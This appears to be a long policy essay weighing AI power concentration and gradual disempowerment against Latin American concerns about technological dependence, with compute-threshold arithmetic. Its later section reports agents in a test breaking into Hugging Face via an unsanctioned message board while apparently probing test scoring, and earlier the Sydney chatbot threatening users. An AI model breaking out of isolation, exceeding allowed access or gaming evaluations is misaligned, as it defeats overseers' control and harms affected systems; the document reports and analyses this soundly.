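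Kulveit and colleagues draw on evolutionary theory in their account of culture. Ideas have always needed people to survive and spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, and may increasingly read one another's work, which would let ideas spread without benefiting people. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm has been small. The example shows that a pattern can persist this way, but not that it can displace human culture.

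The argument about the state is better supported, because political scientists have long studied governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. Rulers who live on oil revenue can buy off the elite and the army and ignore everyone else. A government living on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way, and it could also automate the police and soldiers who might otherwise disobey. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

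Norway is the usual counterexample, because it produces oil and has an excellent democracy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar offers two possible explanations. Norway may have been safe because its institutions were strong before the oil came, in which case other established democracies can be hopeful. Or it may have been safe because oil supplies only about 30% of its revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states, by her rough figures. Norway's example would be much less reassuring if AI eventually supplied nearly all of a state's revenue.

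Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the state to fix the economy could backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens depend on the state for that income while the state no longer depends on them. Giving the state more control over culture creates a similar problem. They propose tracking the loss of human influence, for example by measuring AI's share of output and of major corporate decisions, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

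### How racing leads to accidents

Safety advocates say that developers are racing when they cut precautions because they fear a rival will get ahead. They have an incentive to do this because a company that spends three extra months testing a model bears all the losses from the delay, while the harm from an unsafe model falls mostly on other people. The incentive grows with what the winner stands to gain. A company that expects second place to mean slightly lower profits can wait, but one that expects the winner to dominate everyone else, perhaps for good, may take risks it would otherwise refuse. So the prospect of concentrated power makes accidents more likely before anyone has the power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls race dynamics a "risk amplifier" because they push companies to release systems before testing them adequately.

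Microsoft's release of the Sydney chatbot in February 2023, in open competition with Google, is an early example. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that the company had made Google dance. Within days the chatbot was threatening users and urging a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, and Microsoft hurriedly limited the length of conversations. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to safety-test new models from months to days.

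In February 2026 the pressure came from a customer, the Pentagon, in a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic would not drop its limits on those uses, and the government moved to cut the company off from federal business. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said its contract contained similar limits, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon conceded that the company had rushed, and it amended the terms. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot", although no AI system malfunctioned, so it was not the kind of accident safety advocates fear most. The dispute shows how little time a company has to hold out for a safeguard when a competitor is ready to sign.

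Grey and Segerie also reproduce grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and so is not a neutral examiner. In summer 2025 it graded seven leading developers on their plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans, and gave none of them better than a D. Several of these companies had said they expected to build such systems within the decade, which makes thin plans hard to excuse.

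Governments are racing too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He finds no meaningful regulation of either, only financial and physical limits. This slightly overstates the case, because the European Union's AI Act already places duties on developers of the largest models, but no treaty restrains the United States and China.

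*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The usual reason to race is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack first. The leading state also has to rush to build a technology it may not be able to control. If a democracy succeeds, a few of its officials will hold more power than its constitution was designed to limit.

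Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, so good enough inspection could keep both from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back. Which dilemma they face depends on what the two governments believe. A president who thinks the chance of losing control of AI is tiny and the gains from winning are enormous faces something much closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

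### Countries without a frontier developer

Safety advocates have written much less about countries that aren't leading the race. One exception, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly decides who wins in world politics and that no international agreement stops the race. Under these assumptions, the race ends with one actor dominating the world, a loss of control over AI that kills or permanently disempowers humanity, or a losing superpower starting a war. Middle powers in this scenario can neither compete nor make the superpowers stop.

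Smaller countries can attach themselves to one superpower, a strategy the work calls the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war. With invented odds of 60% for each, all three happen only about one time in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Even then, the smaller country has no recourse if its patron decides to ignore its sovereignty.

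The same work makes an argument more relevant to Latin America, about a world in which AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own research. Even without superintelligence, a middle power would lose much of its diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automated large parts of its economy. Presumably this is because a state bargains by threatening to withhold things such as exports, market access or cooperation, and those threats become risky when a foreign government can order the machines that run its economy to be shut down.

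Brazil's dispute with Washington suggests how this might work, although *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* does not draw this inference. Brazil withstood the 2025 tariffs partly because it sells relatively little to the United States. If American AI systems had been running its ports, banks and tax office, Trump could have made a much worse threat than a tariff on coffee. Brazil might also miss out on the AI revenue that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because the profits would largely be taxable elsewhere. Its government could then depend less on its own workers and more on a foreign supplier.

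A 2026 post from Forethought gives reasons why countries outside the United States might keep some leverage. AI creates value only in combination with factories, expert knowledge, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of these other assets. Heavy use of foreign AI also gives a customer some protection, because the supplier would lose more revenue by cutting it off. Whether adoption weakens or strengthens a country therefore depends on which side could manage longer without the other. A company with customers worldwide could probably manage without Peru for longer than Peru's hospitals could manage without the company's software.

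The post recommends that middle powers trade their help for guaranteed access to frontier models. They could host data centres, invest in the AI companies and, if the United States refused, threaten to supply chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. They should also demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help attack them. The post acknowledges that such a promise would be very hard to verify, and that making it truly binding would require the United States to hand power permanently to an AI system, which US voters might find insane.

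This plan is for Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Latin America has copper, lithium, electricity and a large market, but nothing comparable to Taiwan's chip factories. It could host data centres, but Modern Diplomacy lists this among the lower-value roles in which middle-income states could get stuck. The two views are compatible if the value of hosting depends on the contract. A data centre that comes with guaranteed access to the models it runs is worth more to the host country in a dispute than one that provides only rent and construction jobs.

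*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is less pessimistic about what law can do. A country without a frontier developer can't regulate a model's development, but its market may still give it some say over how companies deploy the model and what they have to demonstrate about it.

Hadshar is more pessimistic about poorer countries. In the interview, she expects rich states to share some of the wealth from automation with their own citizens, but she is much less confident that they will share it abroad, given how little they share now. In her worst case, people in poor countries starve. Bolivian workers could not vote for a share of Californian profits, as American workers might, and would have to ask for one.

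### Is this too speculative?

Much of the case rests on machines that don't exist yet. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be fairly close, and the 69-year gap suggests that neither deserves much weight. The survey also dates from 2023, so it doesn't reflect what the field has learned since.

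*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related objection that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does depend on AI becoming better than people at almost everything, and a war, a financial crash or a technical dead end could prevent that or delay it for decades. Hadshar partly accepts this objection, saying that if AI stayed at its present level forever, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range already seen in history. But she thinks some of the case would still hold if progress were only slower. A president could still buy obedient military systems from several evenly matched companies.

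Other sceptics accept the claims about the technology but trust the institutions. They note that mature democracies almost never have coups and let pensioners and unemployed people vote, though neither group does paid work. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, argues that people who fought for political rights would not calmly give them up. Hadshar agrees that America will probably keep its elections, but replies that rights can remain on paper while the important decisions move elsewhere, and that checks developed over centuries for human speeds may not cope with millions of AI workers. Pensioners are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because they have working children who vote and strike, and nobody would have that backing in a fully automated economy.

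Hadshar lists several ways in which power might stay spread out by default. Competition could give everyone cheap access to good models, and AI could help courts, journalists and ordinary voters see what is going on. If office work is easier to automate than manual work, manual workers may gain bargaining power for a while, which would leave some time to strengthen institutions.

The most difficult objection is that the remedies could concentrate power. An audit that removes secret loyalties from AI systems protects a government from a company, but it would also stop a well-meaning company from disabling its systems when a government abuses them. Closer state oversight of AI laboratories makes a coup by a company harder but a coup by the government easier. Critics raise a similar worry about export controls and about compute thresholds, which set special rules for models trained with large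 amounts of computation. Publicly warning about a scramble for power might also start one.

Some people would welcome concentration, since a single developer would have nobody to race against and fewer people could use AI to help develop biological weapons. 80,000 Hours accepts these benefits but warns that the struggle to become the only developer could be more reckless than ordinary competition. It leaves open whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks from AI on balance.

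The advocates acknowledge how little they know. Hadshar counts only a few dozen people working on the problem, says experts disagree about which route to extreme power matters most, and advises most readers to bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. She favours measures that would help in many scenarios, such as transparency about what companies and governments are doing with AI. When Qureshi asks whether societies should trust companies or governments if they had to choose, Hadshar has no firm answer. She says some people would prefer Google as world dictator and others would prefer the US government. Those who choose the government tend to cite representation and firmer checks on its power, but Peruvians can't vote in American elections.

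## The view that the two worries are the same

In June 2026, a Brazilian policy researcher made the clearest case for joining the two debates, in a survey of AI safety work in Latin America. The researcher thinks people can worry about both superintelligence and sovereignty. In the researcher's view, AI safety advocates and sovereignty critics both fear a slow loss of influence and differ mainly in how far ahead they look.

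Most discussion of AI in the region concerns bias, jobs, surveillance, data and sovereignty. Some critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, object that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom existing systems already harm. The researcher takes this objection seriously and looks for common ground in the slow version of loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, in which people can steadily lose influence without a sudden takeover. Latin Americans have complained for decades of a similar process, which AI would then be speeding up. A country adopts foreign infrastructure, can't easily leave it, and finds that other people now make decisions it used to make.

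### Fit in, build parallel or reshape

The researcher sorts Latin American responses to advanced AI into three postures. Some people fit in by joining Northern laboratories, fellowships and think tanks. Others build parallel systems such as Latam-GPT, on the theory that a country can't shape what it doesn't possess. The researcher prefers the third posture, reshaping, which means taking Northern methods apart and remaking them for the region's purposes. The Brazilian name for this is *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, after the modernists of the 1920s who wanted Brazil to devour European culture instead of copying or refusing it.

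Fitting in and building parallel systems don't require the two worries to overlap much. An engineer who moves to London can work on loss of control without considering sovereignty, and Lula would presumably see that engineer as talent lost abroad, like a footballer sold to a foreign club. Latam-GPT serves sovereignty, but the researcher found no systematic safety tests of it. Reshaping does require an overlap, because it involves safety research that also serves the region.

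The researcher's best example is MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese from a group at the Federal University of Goiás. It tests whether models can be prompted into attacking minorities, and the group found that how reliably a model refuses can change sharply depending on the minority targeted. This work helps Brazilian users and shows developers where their safeguards fail. But a company could fix those safeguards and still leave Brazil just as dependent on it and Brazilian workers just as replaceable. The example shows that the two groups could share research, but not that they share a worry.

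Others in the region have tried to link sovereignty and AI safety through bargaining power. *Strategic Paper Series · The Glasswing Trilogy*, from AIEONME, a new think tank in Argentina's lithium-mining province of Jujuy, proposes a Latin American institute to evaluate frontier models. The region would finance the institute by trading lithium for compute.

### What very capable AI could do to poorer countries

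In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position from the safety side. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety governance. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper. Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, with little or no supervision. In late 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years.

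They argue that this technology would do the most damage where countries are already weak. They describe six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, lasting repressive governments, manipulation on a new scale, deeper cultural subordination, and AI that acts against human values and could kill a great many people or everyone.

The economic argument comes closest to connecting the two debates. Many poorer countries compete on cheap labour. AI would first take over office work that rich-country firms have moved abroad, such as telemarketing and IT support, and the firms could bring this work home and automate it. Better robots would later do the same to factory jobs. Poorer countries' exports would then buy fewer imports, their bargaining power would shrink, and they would rely even more on rich countries. The last few steps resemble Raúl Prebisch's ideas, although Abungu and colleagues take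 the point about exports from recent work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

If this is right, the technology that safety advocates expect would produce the dependence that sovereignty critics oppose. But the argument applies to some Latin American economies more than others. Mexico's assembly plants and Central America's call centres sell labour, so they are badly exposed to automation. Chile mostly sells copper, and Brazil sells soy and iron ore. Demand for these goods might grow in a richer and more automated world.

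A common cause also doesn't make the harms the same. Five of the six dangers fall harder on poor countries because of weaknesses they already have, whereas an AI that killed everyone would affect rich and poor countries alike. A finance minister in Guatemala could accept the whole paper and still rank uncontrolled AI last, because it is the danger Guatemala can do least about.

Abungu and colleagues argue that general concern about AI is not enough, and that anyone who cares about these countries should try to influence how companies develop the most capable systems. They point to Myanmar, where less than 1% of people had internet access in 2011 and about 44% had it by 2020. Foreign platforms brought information and business, but people also used them to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence. The case shows how much harm a product can do in a country its makers scarcely considered.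 It involved no highly capable AI, so it supports the sovereignty critics at least as much as the safety advocates.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a theory that could cover both groups' concerns. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

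A decisive catastrophe starts with one system that reaches almost everything and grows stronger with each step, while an accumulative one starts with many ordinary systems, each affecting its own part of society. The damage in one part then gradually worsens the damage in others.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A handful of conglomerates control AI. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology, and smaller nations must join one or risk economic isolation. Then a cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional wars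 spread. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation on its own.

On this account, "social" risks such as surveillance and unemployment can also affect survival. Kasirzadeh does not discuss Latin American dependence, but it could plausibly be one of the weaknesses that accumulate. If a country's hospitals, banks and electricity grid all run on the same foreign cloud, one fault can reach all of them. A second supplier, which a sovereignty critic would want for political reasons, would also help contain the damage.

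One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows that shocks spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it doesn't show that such shocks become permanent.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the harms are complex but answers that a useful theory has to account for this, and proposes simulations and monitoring to find the thresholds beyond which a system can't recover. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where those thresholds are. Until someone finds them, a ministry in Brasília can't use the theory to work out which of its contracts matter to human survival, and probably very few do.

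The theory is more helpful about who should act. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need central control, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks need many watchdogs that each monitor one sector and share what they find. A country without a frontier developer has little influence over central control, but its central bank or health regulator could start monitoring its own sector now.

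Kasirzadeh's story ends with blackouts and war, an outcome that neither sovereignty critics nor Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. Gradual disempowerment can end with everything running smoothly and people having no say in it, and sovereignty critics likewise object to foreign systems that work well. On this point the critics are closer to Kulveit and colleagues than to Kasirzadeh, whose theory seems designed to include the critics.

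### What happens if the owner changes

The table compares foreign dependence with gradual disempowerment, the safety concern that most resembles it. The comparison is an inference from two separate literatures.

| | Foreign dependence | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses power? | Governments and citizens of the buying country | Most people, including Americans |
| Who gains it? | Foreign companies and their home governments | AI systems, perhaps a few owners, perhaps nobody in particular |
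| How fast? | Over years or decades, and already under way | Over years or decades, mostly still to come |
| Can people reverse it? | Yes, at a cost | Perhaps not |
| What AI does it need? | Today's, or none | AI better than people at almost everything |

The two worries are most alike in how influence is lost. A supplier listens to a customer it needs, and a state listens to citizens whose work and taxes it needs. In both cases the weaker side loses influence when the stronger side can manage without it. Each step also tends to look sensible at the time, such as when a ministry signs a cheaper contract or a company automates a slow department, but nobody ever votes on the combined effect of these steps.

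Suppose a benefits agency in Chile replaces its caseworkers with an American company's AI model. The company can now change how the agency treats claimants, so Chile has lost some control. Chileans have also lost the caseworkers, who could use their judgement, complain to a newspaper or go on strike. The same purchase has caused both losses the two groups fear.

If a Chilean state company then replaces the American model with its own, the foreign dependence ends but the caseworkers are still gone. If the agency keeps the American software but puts the caseworkers back in charge, Chile still depends on a foreign supplier but its people keep most of their influence. Each problem can exist without the other, so they are different problems, even though one purchase can make both worse.

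The difference matters most on a world scale. Theories of dependency divide the world into a centre that gains and a periphery that loses, but gradual disempowerment could harm the centre too. Americans might lose influence over their own economy and government while Brazil still depended on American systems, so Brazilians would lose out twice. Sovereignty critics would normally count it as progress if Brazil caught up with the United States, but catching up would do little to protect Brazilians if ordinary Americans were losing influence too, and it might bring the same loss to Brazil sooner.

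Someone who believes in convergence could reply that dependency also divides people within countries. Cardoso and Faletto wrote about people inside dependent countries who profit from the arrangement, and rich countries have plenty of people who don't. If the centre means the owners of AI rather than the United States, the two accounts fit together much better. A warehouse worker in Ohio and one in São Paulo would both be on the periphery. This works well for the fear that a few people will end up in charge, as in Rose Hadshar's picture of an American oligarchy, but it fails if the owners also lose control of their systems, because then nobody would be at the centre.

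Countries have also escaped dependence. Mexico nationalised its oil industry in 1938, South Korea went from a poor importer to a leading maker of memory chips, and Brazil built Pix. So ordinary dependence falls well short of the irreversible concentration of power that Stead and Hobbs call extreme.

AI might make dependence harder to escape by adding to the loss of skills that already ties countries to their suppliers. That gives sovereignty critics a reason to act early, even if they doubt that machines will ever take over.

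Another weakness of the idea that the worries differ only in time horizon is that dependence would not turn into disempowerment without much better AI. If progress stopped now, Latin America would still depend on foreign suppliers, but most of the case for gradual disempowerment would disappear. The idea also leaves out the coups that Hadshar, Davidson and Finnveden describe, which somebody plans and which might be over in a day.

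### Who already holds both worries

President Lula of Brazil has expressed both worries. *Lula alerta para risco da IA* (Emilio, 2026) quotes a speech he gave in Três Lagoas on 25 June 2026, in which he said his intuition was that AI is a "monster" that will escape human knowledge and regulate itself. He said AI would soon no longer need human beings, who would be losing control of something they had created.

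Lula's remark about AI no longer needing people is very close to the central idea of *Gradual Disempowerment*, though nothing in the report suggests that he had read it. The words Emilio quotes don't mention foreign companies. When Lula criticised those companies in Manila five months later, the reports of his speech did not mention runaway AI. He evidently holds both worries, but these speeches don't show that he thinks of them as one. His remark at the fertiliser plant was also an intuition rather than a policy.

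His audience had reason to be interested. Emilio cites an Ipsos survey for Google in which 71% of Brazilian adults with internet access had used an AI chatbot, compared with 62% worldwide. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026) adds that Brazil ranks second or third in the world for ChatGPT use, depending on the measure.

Evidence from Africa suggests that Lula may be unusual among leaders of countries that import their AI. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, use the term "structural safety" for a group of long-term dangers that includes the concentration of power through AI, weaker democratic oversight and AI with goals that conflict with human welfare. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies from about a dozen countries and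 the Union. Every government presented AI as a route to development. The risks the governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

The documents contain little about power concentration or advanced AI, and not much more about technological dependence. Kenya came closest to the Latin American critics, with a strategy that names data colonialism and the power of platforms as problems. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that public statements are an imperfect guide to what governments do, and that they left out some material because of language. Still, a researcher can group the worries under one heading even if no government treats them as one.

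Specialists in AI risk rank concentrated power near the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, and then assuming that they take practical, affordable precautions.

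Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (the study's name for racing) and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, so the order among the four means very little. When all the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

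The experts estimated that, under business as usual, power centralisation had an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and racing about 17%. Assuming precautions were taken, their estimate fell to 7% for racing but only to 11% for power centralisation. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the problem hard to fix by technical means.

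It is easy to read too much into these percentages. "Catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, which is small compared with what the largest technology companies spend in a year. The experts are specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a proven record. Saeri and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

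The wording is a bigger problem with using the study as evidence of convergence. The study defines power centralisation as AI concentrating "power and resources" in certain groups, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits. A Brazilian who resents paying American cloud companies and an American who fears a coup could both rate that as severe, and their identical scores would hide the disagreement. At least one expert did make the same connection as sovereignty critics, writing that the Global South is "incredibly vulnerable" to the centralisation of AI resources in the North.

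Saeri and colleagues report where their experts live but do not compare the main ratings by region. Of the 211 experts whose region they list, 79% live in North America or Europe. Only three live in Latin America and the Caribbean, too few to show whether experts there see the danger differently.

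## The view that safety policy would deepen dependence

Some critics of the big AI companies regard safety advocates as part of the problem. They argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the power that companies already exercise, and that safety rules favour the firms and states already ahead. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. The most detailed recent versions come from Tunis, Berlin and California, so applying them to Latin America usually requires an extra inference.

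### Extinction as a distraction

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), written at the University of Tunis, puts this view most bluntly. It separates observable dangers, such as lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power, from speculative ones, such as a superintelligence that turns on people. El Louadi argues that confusing the two leads regulators to spend time and money on rules for a hypothetical machine, and lets the dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians, which shields them from antitrust and privacy law. El Louadi also argues that it leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

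*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds that stories about AI catastrophe make social conflicts look like engineering problems. A town in Uruguay that objects to a data centre's use of water has a political dispute with the owner, and better alignment research won't settle it.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more careful case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously and object mainly to how some safety advocates weigh them. They argue that if a 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives counts as ten billion deaths, it outweighs every harm to people alive today, and a violation of somebody's rights counts for almost nothing by comparison. They add that the 1% is a personal judgement about something unprecedented, not an observed frequency.

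Safety advocates can answer the first point without mentioning future generations, since a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The second point is harder to answer because the 1% is still a guess.

To prove that AI safety work distracts from present harms, critics also have to show that the money or attention would otherwise have gone to those harms. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, one of four senators who led the US Senate's AI forums in 2023. This is good evidence of influence, but only one of the nine forums was devoted to long-term dangers, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. And a funder worried about extinction might otherwise have spent the $336 million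 on preventing pandemics rather than on auditing welfare algorithms.

The best direct test suggests that warnings about AI catastrophe don't distract people from immediate harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Immediate harms remained their greater concern throughout. But legislatures have limited time, so they could still neglect one problem for the other even if voters care about both.

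The charge also applies to only part of safety work. El Louadi counts concentrated computing power as an observable harm, and the specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed named the centralisation of power among their top concerns. A warning about AI-assisted coups hardly distracts from corporate power. El Louadi mainly objects to the fear of losing control of AI, and that objection depends on there being no sign of such a loss.

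### The evidence a year later

In the paper, finished on 30 November 2025, El Louadi argues that AI systems which try to improve themselves stall after a cycle or two, that people devised every major new design, and that progress was slowing while spending rose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This last argument was weak even then, because scores can't exceed 100, so a model already near 90 can't gain another 16 points however good it becomes.

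The claim about self-improvement is weaker now than when it was made. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed unaided about 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. AI is therefore helping to build its successors. People still run the research programme, so El Louadi can fairly say that nobody has seen fully automatic self-improvement, but it is much closer than it was.

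El Louadi also found no sign that AI systems could act strategically on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) cites an MIT observatory that has counted 117 break-ins by autonomous AI, all of which began with American technology.

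METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking power over people. But AI agents do break into systems, so a sceptic now has to argue that companies can contain this behaviour. A Brazilian hospital that suffered such a break-in would have reason to agree with both sovereignty critics and safety advocates.

### How safety rules can raise the cost of entry

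The second charge concerns four kinds of restriction: compute thresholds, licences, export controls and closed weights.

Under a compute threshold, developers that train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations take on extra duties, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and reporting to a regulator. Lawmakers like thresholds because a company can estimate its computation before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A fixed cost of $3 million would add about 20% to a $14 million training run and only 0.3% to a $1 billion one.

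Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. The delay alone can hurt a small company. A start-up in Buenos Aires with enough money for eighteen months would use up a third of it during a six-month wait. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, which made critics suspect that the leading companies wanted to shut out competitors. But he also asked for lighter treatment of small companies, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian safety bill, so its record doesn't show a consistent plan to capture the regulator. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that licences and thresholds may favour established laboratories, depending on their design.

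Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit sales to China of advanced chips, defined by their processing power and the speed of the connections between them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a much wider scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It gave easy access to 18 allies, none of them Latin American, kept strict bans on rivals and set quotas for most other countries.

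With closed weights, a company keeps a model's trained parameters on its own servers, and customers can only send requests. The company can then watch for misuse, and customers can't remove the safeguards. But a Latin American developer also can't build on the parameters or keep the model running after a dispute with the company.

### Would a threshold catch a Latin American model?

Gupta and Reddie (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, make the strongest version of the second charge in *The LLM Mirage*. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computation went into it. They give two military examples that fall far below any compute threshold. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware, and a Chinese dataset is used to train software to find the radar and missile components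 on American destroyers.

They argue that compute rules therefore leave many weapons uncovered while rationing access by wealth and alliances. They write that for the Global South, this kind of safety means "enforced technological underdevelopment". Thresholds keep local developers out and force countries to rent from Northern companies. Meanwhile, governments in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America import surveillance systems that the same rules do not cover.

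Whether thresholds keep local developers out is partly a matter of arithmetic. Training a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. CENIA, the Chilean centre behind Latam-GPT, does not appear to have published its training compute, so any comparison needs assumptions. Suppose the team began with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it on another trillion tokens, which is probably generous. That takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²³ operations. Meta had already used about 15 trillion tokens.

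| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| EU guideline for a "general-purpose" model | 10²³ |
| Assumed regional training | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| Meta's original training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | 10²⁶ |

The regional training used about 1/24 of the computation that triggers the EU's stricter duties and about 1/240 of the amount set by California's law. Adding Meta's share still leaves the total below both thresholds. California's law counts the computation used to train an existing model that a developer builds on, but it reserves the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

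Only the EU's lowest threshold might matter, and its requirements would not stop the project. A Latin American team that trained such a model from scratch and offered it in Europe would have to document it and adopt a copyright policy, although open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements. A team that adapts someone else's model is generally exempt unless it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

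Safety advocates are right that current thresholds exempt small developers, but that may change because the thresholds are fixed numbers and computing tends to get cheaper. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it rents for $2 an hour, reaching the EU's stricter threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. Brazil's national AI plan has a budget of around 23 billion reais, so Brazil could afford to cross that threshold.

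The diffusion framework would have mattered more, but not to a project the size of Latam-GPT. It required no licence for orders equivalent to up to about 1,700 H100s and did not count them towards a country's quota. On the same assumptions, that many chips could do the regional training in about a week.

The framework would have been an obstacle to a large project. Approved American cloud companies could have put up to 7% of their computing capacity in any one quota country without counting against that country's quota. Brazilian companies could not have qualified for the same status. The easiest way to get a huge amount of compute in São Paulo would have been to rent it from an American company, which is what Gupta and Reddie say such rules encourage. In May 2025, before most of the framework's requirements applied, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. By December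 the administration had approved sales of powerful chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, which makes it harder to believe that the United States decides who gets them based on danger alone.

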